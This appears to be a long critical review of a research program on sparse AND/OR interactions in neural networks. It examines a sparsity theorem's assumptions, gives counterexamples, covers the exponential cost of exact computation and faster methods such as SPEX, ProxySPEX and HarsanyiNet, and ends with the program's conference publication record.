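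An interaction affects the score only when all its variables are visible. If m of the n variables are visible at random, the chance of this for a given set of k is $q_{m,k}=\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The average score is therefore

$$\bar u^{(m)}=q_{m,1}A^{(1)}+q_{m,2}A^{(2)}+\dots+q_{m,M}A^{(M)}.$$

With three of the five variables visible, the average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The paper's figure of 1.8 comes from scoring one of the ten triples as 0 instead of 1. The averages for zero to five visible variables are 0, 0.4, 1, 1.9, 3.2 and 5, which satisfy the second assumption, and the third with p = 2.

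Together, those two assumptions confine the averages to a band:

$$0\le\bar u^{(m)}\le m^{p}\,\bar u^{(1)}.$$

The averages depend on only M unknown sums, so bounding the averages also bounds the sums. Ren and colleagues conclude that each $A^{(k)}$ grows no faster than $n^{p+\delta}$, where the correction δ depends on how the sums of different orders offset each other.

A sum of effects isn't yet a number of interactions, because positive and negative effects of the same order partly cancel. To allow for this, the proof uses a cancellation ratio,

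$$\eta^{(k)}=\frac{\sum_{|S|=k}I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k}|I(S)|},$$

which is 1 or −1 when all the order-k effects have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. Dividing $A^{(k)}$ by this ratio recovers the total strength of the order-k interactions. Every salient interaction has a strength of at least τ, the threshold, so the number of them, $R^{(k)}$, satisfies

$$R^{(k)}\le\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{|S|=k}|I(S)|=\frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}.$$

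Substituting the limit on $A^{(k)}$ gives the paper's bound, of order $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta^{(k)}|)$. In the five-variable example, all effects are positive, so η is 1. With τ = 0.5, the bound is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, twice the true number.

The last inequality holds for any list of numbers. If the strengths add up to 10 and each salient one is at least 0.5, at most 20 can be salient. The theorem is therefore informative only if the assumptions keep the total strength low, and they don't when effects cancel.

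### When effects cancel

If someone adds 3 to the effect of one pair of variables in any network and subtracts 3 from the effect of another pair, none of the averages changes, so the second and third assumptions hold exactly as before. Repeating this for sets of other sizes could give the network hundreds of new salient interactions without changing the averages, and the difference would show up only in η.

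Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes much higher when η is close to zero, but argue that it still falls far below the number of possible interactions unless η is exponentially small. Their argument concerns large n. With ten variables, only 252 interactions of order five are possible, so even moderate cancellation can push the bound above that number.

In their August 2026 statement, Zhang and colleagues measured a similar ratio for AND and OR interactions together. It averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, so about 60 to 75 per cent of the strength cancelled. The ratio was 0.1 or lower on about 3 per cent of the language models' inputs and 13 per cent of the image networks'. Typical cancellation is therefore substantial but not extreme, although Zhang and colleagues found that the high-order interactions language models acquire late in fine-tuning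 cancel almost entirely.

The ratio also limits what the theorem can predict. According to Ren and colleagues, their theory guarantees sparsity on common tasks "without a need of actually computing the interactions". They suggest checking the second and third assumptions on a random sample of masked inputs, using t runs for each number of visible variables instead of $2^n$ runs in total. This estimates the averages well, even for long inputs, but the averages don't determine η, which researchers can't obtain exactly without the interactions.

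### The test on three language models

Ren and colleagues took opening passages of at least 30 words from paragraphs in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and had each model predict the next word. They masked only ten meaningful words in each passage. They set the threshold for a salient interaction at 5 per cent of the largest one. The table gives their results, with average values of p from the published version.

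| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with monotonic averages | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Salient interactions, monotonic sentences | 29.06 | 50.71 | 30.16 |
| Salient interactions, other sentences | 42.67 | 79.71 | 65.94 |
| Upper bound | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |

Ten words have 1,024 subsets, so 29 to 51 salient interactions are 3 to 5 per cent of the possible total. The value of p was mostly between about 0.9 and 1.5, so the average score fell gradually under masking. These results are encouraging for the second and third assumptions, at least on the sentences tested.

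The choice of sentences probably helped. Ren and colleagues dropped those for which the model predicted a word such as "the", and those where showing the ten words raised the log-odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. A score that rises a long way overall is more likely to rise at each step, though it makes sense to explain only confident and meaningful predictions.

Comparing the number of salient interactions with the bound adds much less. The bound is about six times the actual number, but as the formula stands, it equals the total strength of the interactions divided by the threshold, so it could not have been lower than the actual number for any network. The bounds do show that the total strength was roughly 9 to 15 times that of the largest interaction. They also vary greatly between sentences, with standard deviations of 125 to 287, so they are probably much less restrictive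 for some sentences than the averages suggest.

The remaining 10 to 15 per cent of sentences violate the second assumption. Their interactions were also sparse, although there were about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many as in the other sentences. This supports the observation that networks have few salient interactions, but the theorem can't explain the sparsity in these sentences because it doesn't apply to them. Whatever does explain it may also explain the sparsity in the sentences that satisfy the assumption.

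Other experiments in the paper support the observation. A small network trained on a table of television-news data had about 54 salient interactions at a 10 per cent threshold. Two recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, also had relatively sparse interactions, as did image networks for handwritten digits when the regions grew from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels.

### Does the first assumption contain the conclusion?

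Ren and colleagues set M = 9 for the test above. Since n was 10, this excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

Even this mild assumption seems to have failed on some sentences. The paper's averages without the order-ten interaction are 28.73 for OPT, 50.53 for LLaMA and 30.13 for Aquila, which are 0.33, 0.18 and 0.03 lower than the figures for monotonic sentences. If both sets of averages cover the same sentences and differ in no other way, the order-ten interaction was salient in about a third of OPT's sentences, 18 per cent of LLaMA's and 3 per cent of Aquila's.

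Ren and colleagues also plotted interaction strength by order for some sentences, and the high-order interactions were close to zero. But they extracted both AND and OR interactions for these plots, and the theorem covers only AND interactions. To remove noise, they also let the optimizer change each score by up to 4 per cent of the difference between the scores for the full and the fully masked input. An interaction of order five combines 32 scores, so these changes can alter it by up to 128 per cent of that difference. The plots therefore show that a description without strong high-order interactions comes close to the models' scores, but not that the original scores have no high-order AND interactions.

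The assumption matters because the other two allow very long lists of salient interactions. Suppose a network's score equals the square root of the number of visible words, so each further word adds less than the one before. This network handles masked inputs well and satisfies the third assumption with p = 0.5. Yet all 1,023 possible AND interactions among ten words are salient. The effects are 1 for single words, −0.59 for pairs and 0.49 for triples, and the effect for all ten words is still −0.35.

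With M = 9, raising the score of the full sentence from 3.16 to 3.51 satisfies the first assumption as well, because it makes the order-ten interaction zero. The other 1,022 interactions don't change. The function then meets all three assumptions, with p at about 1.5 and no cancellation within any order, yet nearly every possible interaction is salient. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound for this function is well above 1,023. But with ten variables and M = 9, the assumptions alone don't guarantee sparsity.

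The program's current practice handles this example much better than the theorem does. If the list may include OR interactions, twelve salient interactions are enough: one for each of the ten words, an OR over all ten and an AND over all ten.

For long inputs, the first assumption alone rules out almost all possible interactions. A hundred variables have about $10^{30}$ subsets, but if interactions stop at order five, at most 79 million can be non-zero. If they stop at order nine, the maximum is about 2.1 trillion. To this extent the proof assumes what it sets out to show, but 79 million interactions wouldn't make a readable explanation, so the other assumptions are still needed. If M stays fixed while n grows, δ shrinks towards zero or below, and the limit on each $A^{(k)}$ grows roughly like $n^p$ instead of $n^M$. With p = 1.18, going from ten variables to a hundred would multiply that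 limit by about 15.

The sparsity claim therefore depends on whether M stays fixed as the input gets longer, and experiments with ten words can't settle that. A network whose interactions reach order five on ten words might reach order five on a hundred, or order fifty, and only order fifty would undermine the claim. The value of p could also change with length, though the sampling method that Ren and colleagues propose would make it possible to check this with fairly little computation.

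A review presentation at Seoul National University's IDEA Lab in April 2026 sorted the support for the first assumption into empirical evidence, heuristic reasoning and precedent. The heuristic reasoning is that an AND among 100 variables would vanish if any one of them were masked, and such an elaborate pattern looks like over-fitting. This is plausible, but it limits the assumption to networks that haven't over-fitted. Ren and colleagues found in their study of training dynamics that networks acquire higher-order interactions late in training. The precedent is that earlier measures of interaction often ignored high orders, which is reasonable in a summary but isn't evidence that those terms are zero.

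### The effect of the threshold

The theorem assumes that τ is a small fixed number. In the experiments, τ is set relative to the largest interaction on each input, so one very large interaction can make many others count as negligible.

Ren and colleagues discuss a score that is 1 when an odd number of variables is visible and −1 when the number is even. With ten variables, an interaction of order k has size $2^k-1$, from 1 for a single variable to 1,023 for the full set. None of the 1,023 interactions is zero, but only 386 exceed a threshold of 5 per cent of the largest, or about 51.

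A short list of salient interactions can also omit a good deal of the score. In the modified square-root example, the twelve salient interactions account for only two-thirds of the full sentence's score. Hundreds of interactions below the threshold make up the rest.

Ren and colleagues defend their threshold by arguing that interactions below it are nearly always exactly zero. An interaction is a sum of many scores, and they consider it unrealistic for that sum to be tiny by coincidence. In their view, either the network lacks the pattern and the terms cancel exactly, or the effect is considerable. If they are right, the exact threshold would hardly matter. But they also report that strengths below the threshold fall off roughly exponentially, which suggests a gradual decline instead of a gap.

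The effect of the threshold depends on the shape of that decline. If strengths fall exponentially from the largest, lowering the threshold from 5 to 1 per cent increases the number of salient interactions by about half. If the second-largest interaction is half the size of the largest, the third a third, and so on, the number rises from 20 to 100. The reported pattern is closer to the exponential case, so the sparsity finding probably doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

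The exact counts are harder to compare. In the fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues give 50 to 150 as the typical number of salient interactions, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports about 50 per input. The program's papers use different thresholds, allow different amounts of noise removal, and sometimes include OR interactions, so a difference between counts of 30 and 80 may come from these settings and not from the networks.

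### Cases where interactions aren't sparse

The paper lists five situations in which the result can fail.

The variance of random noise grows by a factor of $2^{|S|}$, so a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the full change in score becomes 5.7 per cent for an interaction of order five and 32 per cent for one of order ten. The same noise would shift the average over the 252 inputs with five visible variables by only about 0.06 per cent. A network can therefore satisfy the second and third assumptions even when many of the interactions extracted from it come from noise. Ren and colleagues recommend removing small noise before extracting interactions, but this can also remove real high-order patterns that are weak.

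The score that alternates between 1 and −1 depends only on the number of visible variables. Ren and colleagues point out that it breaks the monotonicity assumption. The square-root score also depends only on the number of visible words, but it rises steadily and is still not sparse.

**High-order OR relationships.** A network might recognize the sky from any one of many blue patches. AND interactions describe this very inefficiently, but Ren and colleagues would treat the whole OR as a single concept, remove it, and expect the rest to be sparse. Of the five cases, this is the most likely to occur in ordinary networks, because photographs and sentences often contain several cues for the same answer. It also creates a tension within the proof, because redundant cues make a network robust to masking, which reduces p, but also fill an AND-only list with high-order terms.

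If the score is the sine of the sum of the visible variables, it rises and falls repeatedly and has interactions of arbitrarily high order.

Ren and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on its 1,000 training samples, and p was between about 9.9 and 19.7. Even the lower value makes the limit $n^p$ about eight billion, far more than the 1,023 possible interactions. The experiment supports their claim that sparsity depends on the task as well as the network's architecture.

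The third assumption is also not necessary for sparsity. If a network's only interaction is between two words, neither of which has any effect alone, then $\bar u^{(1)}$ is zero while $\bar u^{(2)}$ is positive. No value of p then satisfies the assumption, even though the network has only one interaction. This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues, who claim only that their conditions are sufficient, but it means that a large p doesn't prove that a network has many interactions.

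### Whether sparse interactions must recur

Ren and colleagues also argue that sparsity and universal matching imply that salient interactions recur across inputs, a property they call transferability. They reason by contradiction that if these interactions didn't recur, each input would trigger a different set, and the total number of patterns in the network would be "explosively large".

But neither premise limits that total, because sparsity and universal matching each apply to one input at a time. Suppose a network has memorized 1,000 photographs and responds to each with 50 interactions that occur in no other photograph. Both premises hold for every photograph, and the network has 50,000 patterns in all. That may be undesirable, but it isn't contradictory, and large networks have far more than 50,000 parameters. The argument needs a further premise about how many patterns a network can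 store or is likely to learn.

Measurements provide better support for recurrence. Li and Zhang measured it directly in 2023, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested it again on 50 photographs of people wearing glasses and 100 scans of motorbikes, each divided into nine parts. A dictionary of the 100 most frequent salient interactions covered 83.0 per cent of the salient interactions in an average photograph and 68.7 per cent in an average scan. Nine parts allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues built the dictionary from the same inputs they tested it on, which raises the figures somewhat, but random overlap can't explain results this large. Recurrence is therefore a reasonable empirical finding for inputs of the same class, although the proof doesn't establish it.

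### Later versions of the proof

Later papers often state the result with fewer qualifications. In their paper on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues give the bound as $O(n^{\xi}/\tau)$, with ξ usually between 1.9 and 2.2, and omit the cancellation ratio. If ξ corresponds to p + δ, the measured values of p imply a correction δ between 0.7 and 1.1, which contributes nearly as much to the exponent as p does.

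*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) repeats the three conditions unchanged. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) relaxes the first by allowing high-order interactions to be "zero or negligible". This is more realistic, but the proof drops those terms. Many individually negligible effects can add up to a large total, so the relaxed version also needs a limit on their sum.

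The proof's extension to OR interactions also leaves a gap. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* argues that the result covers them because an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "masked" and "present" swapped. But then the assumptions must hold in their swapped form too. The swapped third assumption would require that masking a few variables cause a substantial share of the output drop that masking many causes. If a network's output barely changes when the first few words are masked but drops quickly as more are masked, the network can satisfy the original third assumption with a small p, but the swapped version only with a very large p, if at all.

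The August 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues contains a different argument and no longer limits the order of interactions. It keeps monotonicity and adds smoothness, which means that the average gain from one more visible variable can't change abruptly. With the full score scaled to less than 1, the condition is

$$\big|\bar v^{(i+2)}-2\bar v^{(i+1)}+\bar v^{(i)}\big|\le\frac{C}{n},$$

where $\bar v^{(i)}$ is the average score with i variables visible and C is a constant. For each sequence of averages, they find the smallest total of order-by-order AND and OR sums that reproduces it within a tolerance ε. Dividing this total by ηε gives the bound on the number of salient interactions.

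This version is better because it covers AND and OR interactions together. For example, it allows the square-root score and correctly treats it as simple. But the bound still depends on η, which Zhang and colleagues measured rather than derived. They evaluated the smallest total on 10,000 randomly drawn sequences for each setting and reported the 95th percentile. This shows what is typical of sequences drawn this way, which may differ from those of real networks. At their usual tolerance of 2 per cent of the full change in score, and with the average η for language models, the bound can't be lower than about 130. They found 10 to 79 salient interactions in practice, so most of the observed sparsity remains unexplained.

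The new argument and the restatements come from the same group. Researchers at Berkeley have separately found evidence that interactions are sparse, but their measurements and algorithms don't test these assumptions. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) argues that deep networks succeed because most useful functions are built from simple parts that each depend on only a few inputs. This idea sounds similar, but it doesn't imply that interactions are sparse. For example, a network can determine whether ten digits contain an odd number of ones in nine simple steps, each combining two values, but Ren and colleagues expect sparsity to fail on this counting task.

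## The exponential cost and the methods that reduce it

Calculating interactions exactly requires the network's score on every masked input, and each extra variable doubles the number of masked inputs. Ten variables require 1,024 runs of the network, twenty require about a million, and a hundred require about $10^{30}$. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only about ten more variables in the same time. In the fine-tuning study of May 2026, Zhang and colleagues took 30 to 50 seconds to calculate the interactions for one input, with roughly ten words as variables. At that rate, twenty words would take 9 to 14 hours and thirty words one to two years.

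In general, a better formula can't avoid the exponential number of runs. Computing the interaction among all n variables requires adding or subtracting every score in the table, so anyone who skips a run has to guess its score. Every shortcut therefore depends on an assumption about the network's scores.

Zhang and colleagues list the exponential cost among their method's limitations. They offer two remedies: explaining fewer variables, and using three faster algorithms from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In their own experiments, they use only the first, and their pseudocode still loops over every subset.

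### What a choice of ten words hides

When a user picks ten words from a prompt of a hundred, the other ninety stay visible in every run. Interactions between chosen and unchosen words still affect the score, and the method credits them to the chosen words alone. If R is the set of unchosen words, the measured AND interaction of a set S of chosen words is

$$I_{\mathrm{measured}}(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq R} I(S\cup L).$$

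With ninety unchosen words, each measured effect is a sum of $2^{90}$ (about $10^{27}$) interactions. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule as a step in one of the faster algorithms.

Their running example is the review "Her acting never fails to impress". In the model they explain, "never" and "fails" each have a negative effect, but the pair has a strongly positive one. Suppose "fails" alone has an effect of −1 and the pair an effect of 2. A user who chose "fails" and left "never" visible would measure an effect of 1 for "fails". That effect has the wrong sign and looks as if it came from a single word.

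A redundant word can get an effect of zero. If the user chooses only "boring" from the "boring and disappointing" review, for example, masking it may not change the model's output because "disappointing" is still there.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a few salient words are usually enough to study how interaction strength is distributed over orders, which doesn't require a full list of interactions. But selecting words distorts this distribution more than anything else. If a prompt has a hundred words and the user picks ten at random, 58 per cent of order-five interactions contain no chosen word and are absorbed into the constant term. Another 34 per cent contain exactly one and look like single-word effects. Deliberate selection should do better, and the problem is smaller when the chosen words make up most of the prompt. Even so, the program's finding that low-order interactions dominate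 is most reliable for short inputs.

The group also reports that explanations with fewer than ten text segments often capture a language model's inference patterns, but a close match to the model's scores applies only to the words chosen for the analysis.

Grouping avoids the fixed background. If the user divides a hundred words into ten sentences of ten words each, every word is masked in some runs. The explanation is coarser, though, because the effect of one sentence combines 1,023 interactions among its words, and the effect of a pair of sentences combines about a million. Grouping suits a question such as which paragraph of a contract mattered, but it can't show that a network has learned a phrase inside one of the groups.

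### A network built for the purpose

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to run the network on masked inputs by changing the network itself. Each internal neuron depends on a fixed set of input variables and returns zero if any of them is masked, so it works as an AND switch. Its value is a weighted sum of neurons from earlier layers, set to zero unless all of those neurons are active, so it depends on every variable that they depend on.

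The network's output is a weighted sum of these neurons. If neuron u has the activation $z_u$, the output weight $w_u$ and the variable set $R_u$, then $w_uz_u$ is its contribution to the AND interaction of $R_u$. The Shapley value of variable i follows from a single ordinary run:

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{u:\,i\in R_u}\frac{w_u z_u}{|R_u|}.$$

In the three-word example that introduced the method, such a network could have neurons that contribute 1 for word 1, 1 for word 2 and 2 for the pair. Word 1 then gets 1 + 2/2 = 2, the same Shapley value as before, without the eight masked runs. The extra arithmetic grows with the number of variables times the number of neurons, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the network.

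An earlier design called ShapNet also gave exact Shapley values in one run, but it had to limit interactions to a few variables, usually four, which HarsanyiNet does not.

This speed requires building and training a network in this form, so HarsanyiNet can't explain an existing language model. It also provides no evidence that ordinary networks have sparse interactions, because it can't have more non-zero interactions than neurons. Researchers could still use it to test the program's other methods. For example, they could check whether the AND–OR optimizer recovers the correct AND interactions, which can be read from HarsanyiNet's neurons.

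### Finding interactions without listing them

The Berkeley researchers accept that a few interactions account for most of a network's behaviour under masking, and use this to avoid most of the runs of the network. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues call the list of AND interactions by its mathematical name, the Möbius transform. Their algorithm, the sparse Möbius transform, resembles the pooled blood tests once proposed for finding syphilis among soldiers. Each test covers many people, and most pools are expected to be negative.

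The algorithm starts with a small selection of variables and leaves the rest visible. As shown above, each measured effect is then a sum of many interactions. If nearly all interactions are zero, many of these sums contain only one nonzero interaction.

When a sum contains a single interaction, the algorithm identifies it by repeating the runs with one more variable masked throughout. The sum falls to zero if the interaction includes that variable and stays the same if it doesn't. Doing this for each variable shows which ones belong to the interaction. If the sum changes to some other value, it must contain several interactions. The algorithm then tries other selections of variables and subtracts the interactions it has already identified, which often leaves only one interaction in a sum that had contained two.

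Kang and colleagues illustrate the saving on a six-word review reduced to four interactions, where the algorithm needs 56 runs instead of 64. The saving is much larger for long inputs. In a simulation with 1,000 variables and 100 non-zero interactions, the algorithm recovered all 100 interactions from roughly 100,000 runs, out of about $10^{301}$ possible masked inputs.

By their main theorem, K non-zero interactions among n variables can be found with a number of runs proportional to Kn, in time proportional to $Kn^2$, if the interactions are scattered uniformly at random over all subsets. A random subset of a hundred variables has about fifty members, so the theorem applies to functions quite unlike the networks in the program's experiments, where interactions among few variables dominate.

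A companion theorem fits them better. It covers interactions of at most t variables, needs a number of runs proportional to $Kt\log n$, and tolerates some noise. Zhang and colleagues give the cost as $O(nK\log n)$, which matches neither theorem. The companion theorem still assumes that interactions are placed independently, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that words that interact strongly in pairs are likely to appear together in larger interactions too.

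They also calculated every AND interaction for three real models with about 20 variables each: a decision-tree model for breast cancer and two language models, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions. Fitting the scores almost perfectly took a few thousand interactions, well under 1 per cent of the million possible. This supports sparsity in the sense that only a small fraction of the interactions is needed. But a few thousand is too many to read, and far more than the 10 to 150 in the program's lists. Part of the difference comes from the OR interactions and noise removal that the program uses to shorten its lists. The rest may be because the number of interactions grows considerably between ten and twenty variables.

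### Two ways to write the same scores

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sparse Möbius transform fails on real language models because AND interactions amplify noise. It keeps the sparse search but replaces AND interactions with Fourier terms.

A Fourier term for a set T contributes $F(T)$ when an even number of its members are visible and $-F(T)$ when the number is odd:

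$$v(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(x_S).$$

In the three-word example, the Fourier terms are 1.5 for the empty set, −1 for word 1, −1 for word 2, and 0.5 for the pair. With both words visible, they give the correct score of 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.

Each Fourier term is an average over the whole table, so independent errors in the scores largely cancel. With ten variables, a 1 per cent error in each score produces an error of about 0.03 per cent in a Fourier term and 5.7 per cent in an AND interaction of order five.

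Converting Fourier terms back to AND interactions takes one line:

$$I(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T).$$

The arithmetic in this step is straightforward, as Kang and colleagues say, but the factor $2^{|S|}$ again amplifies errors. An error of 0.01 in the Fourier term for a set of five words changes the AND interaction of that set by 0.32. The Fourier basis makes the search more reliable, but high-order AND interactions derived from it can still be inaccurate.

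The choice of basis also determines what counts as simple. The table gives the number of non-zero terms, including any constant term.

| Pattern | AND interactions | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| AND of three words | 1 | 8 |
| AND of ten words | 1 | 1,024 |
| OR of ten words | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| Whether an odd or even number of ten words is visible | 1,024 | 1 |
| Squared count of ten visible words | 55 | 56 |

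An AND of k variables takes one AND term but $2^k$ Fourier terms, each of size $1/2^k$. Parity, the odd-or-even rule, is one Fourier term but takes $2^n$ AND terms if it covers all n variables. For a three-word phrase such as "take it easy", the AND basis is easier to read, because the phrase would be hard to recognize in eight Fourier terms of equal size.

The two bases agree more closely when all interactions are of low order. A function with K AND interactions of order three or less has at most 8K Fourier terms, and the same limit holds in the other direction. Sparsity in one basis is therefore evidence of sparsity in the other only if the orders are low, and even then the number of terms can differ by a factor of eight.

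### SPEX on long inputs

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, chooses its masked inputs so that each calculated sum contains many Fourier terms, of which usually only one is large. To identify the large term's set of words, the algorithm repeats the runs with a fixed pattern of words switched between visible and masked. The sign of the sum flips if the set shares an odd number of words with the pattern.

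A series of such patterns gives each set its own sequence of signs. Kang and colleagues take the patterns from a BCH code, which engineers use to correct errors in digital messages. A standard decoder can identify the set even when noise corrupts some of the signs. Like the earlier algorithm, SPEX subtracts each term it finds and searches for more.

With the settings used in most of the tests, SPEX needs 43,008 runs for inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 words and 16,128 for inputs of 8 to 11 words. An exact calculation with ten words needs only 1,024. SPEX therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs at the input sizes the program usually works with, and becomes useful only above about 14 variables.

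Kang and colleagues tested it on 160 film reviews with a small sentiment model. They predicted the model's scores on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each review and measured the fit with R².

| Words in review | SPEX | Best single-word method | Best other interaction method | Fourier terms found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 209 |
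| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | too slow | 118 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | too slow | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow | 82 |

The reported gain over single-variable methods on long inputs is up to 20 per cent. On the longest reviews, 82 terms predicted the scores better than separate weights for more than a thousand words, which is strong evidence that interactions matter and that a few of them can account for much of the scores.

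The decline from 370 terms to 82 in the last column probably means that SPEX misses more interactions in longer reviews, since these presumably don't contain fewer interactions than short ones. The fit also declines, leaving 29 per cent of the variation unexplained on the longest reviews. This variation may come from many small interactions, which would be evidence against sparsity, or from a few large ones that the search did not find.

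Results on question answering were more mixed. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions about paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, SPEX reached an R² of 0.48, compared with 0.44 for the best single-word method. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, it reached 0.63 on inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, compared with 0.53.

HotpotQA also allows a check that doesn't depend on fit, because people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX's top interactions matched these sentences better than the other interaction methods' did. In one case with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But the model may not have used the same sentences a reader needs.

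In the most persuasive test, Kang and colleagues changed the input without masking it. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92 per cent of the time. A Shapley-based method attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

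*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. Like the change of occupation in the program's robbery case, this result connects an interaction to the model's behaviour on ordinary text. It is a single example, and the article doesn't report replacing only "pulling" and "lever", which would show whether all four words were necessary.

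### Learning a cheaper stand-in

Tens of thousands of runs still take a lot of compute for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by assuming hierarchy, meaning that interactions among many variables come with interactions among subsets of those variables. When they took the set of variables in one of the largest Fourier terms found by SPEX and removed one variable, the smaller set also belonged to one of the largest terms more than 80 per cent of the time.

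ProxySPEX masks words at random, records the model's scores, and trains boosted decision trees to predict them. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A path through a tree naturally represents an AND because it might test whether "never" is visible and then whether "fails" is. The algorithm then converts the trees to Fourier terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the fit on long film reviews and on captioned images.

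Butler and colleagues compared the method with lasso regression, which gives each variable a single weight, on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images. The method's fit was about 15 to 25 per cent better on average, and masking the variables it selected changed the model's output over 20 per cent more. It needed a tenth as many runs as SPEX, but was only about three times faster for the reviews and five times faster for the images, because training the trees also takes time.

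The evidence for hierarchy is less informative than it looks. It comes only from terms that SPEX had already recovered, though the missing terms can't account for much of the variation because Butler and colleagues required an R² above 0.9. More importantly, a lone AND of three words appears in the Fourier basis as eight terms of equal size, one for each subset. These terms form a perfect hierarchy even if no single word or pair has an AND interaction of its own. High hierarchy is therefore expected if the program's AND patterns are real, but other functions produce it too.

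ProxySPEX fails when this assumption is false. In a simulation, boosted trees poorly fitted a function made of ten random Fourier terms, each with five variables, and no smaller terms. Masking any single variable did not change the function's output on average, so the trees had no useful first split.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) quickly estimates Shapley values for networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes. It trains a compact stand-in with the same connections as the graph, assuming that distant nodes affect each other mainly through the nodes between them. On small molecules, the stand-in's Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones after as few as 50 runs, 10 to 100 times fewer than two sampling methods needed. The method also gives Shapley interaction indices, which redistribute Harsanyi's effects. It doesn't require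 sparsity, so a network with many interactions can still take little computation to explain if those interactions follow the graph.

### How much of the sparsity claim the fast methods support

The Berkeley papers provide the best evidence for sparsity from outside the group. They use other models, a different basis and much longer inputs, and they measure the fit on masked inputs that the algorithm didn't use, so the search alone can't explain a good fit. For inputs of up to about 30 words, a few hundred terms predicted nearly all of the variation.

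However, a good fit on random masks is weak evidence against high-order AND interactions, whose absence the program's sparsity theorem requires. Random masks hide about half the variables, so a review of 1,000 words almost always loses between 450 and 550 of them. An AND of ten words is active in only one of 1,024 such inputs, so ignoring it barely changes R², even though it is always active on the original text. If their effects are equal, an AND of five words accounts for about an eighth as much variation as a single word.

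The objection that masked inputs are unlike ordinary text applies to the Berkeley papers too, since they mostly replace hidden words with an "unknown" token. They also don't test whether interactions recur across inputs of the same class, which Li and Zhang require before calling them concepts.

Adopting these algorithms would also change what the program calculates. Butler and colleagues give formulas that convert Fourier terms into either a list of AND interactions or a list of OR interactions, but the program's current method searches for the shortest mixture of the two. That search has one adjustable number for each of the $2^n$ masked inputs, so it would remain impossible for an input of a hundred words even if the scores took no time to compute.

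## Conference record, peer review and citations

Leading machine-learning conferences have accepted papers from Zhang's program every year since 2021. Referees evidently found the work original and competent enough to present, but acceptance doesn't resolve the objections about matching, baselines and sparsity. Researchers outside the group seem to have discussed its claims much less.

### Where the papers appeared

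According to dblp, Zhang and his co-authors published at least 20 conference papers on interactions from 2021 to 2025. The table below includes the group's separate measure for pairs of variables and adds one paper from 2026. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the main machine learning conferences, CVPR and ICCV specialize in computer vision, and AAAI covers AI in general.

| Year | Conferences | Main subjects |
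|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AAAI (2), ICLR (2), ICCV, NeurIPS | Groups of words, dropout, inputs altered to fool a network |
| 2022 | ICLR | Pairs of variables |
| 2023 | ICML (3), CVPR, ICLR, NeurIPS | Sparsity, recurrence, learned baselines, HarsanyiNet |
| 2024 | ICLR (2), AAAI, ICML, NeurIPS | Sparsity proof, shared interactions, training dynamics |
| 2025 | AAAI, ICML | Training dynamics, importance scores for groups of variables |
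| 2026 | ICLR | Legal judgments |

The 2026 entry is the study of legal language models by Chen, Huang and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite as an ICLR paper in their fine-tuning study. The row may be incomplete because dblp's record ends in 2025.

The group has also published in journals. Its unified account of 14 methods for scoring individual variables appeared in 2024 in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading computer vision journal. The article on first principles by Zhou and colleagues appeared in a Chinese engineering journal in 2025. A blurb on that journal's website credits an "expert" who "established the interaction theory system", but the expert appears to be one of the authors, so this is not an outside endorsement.

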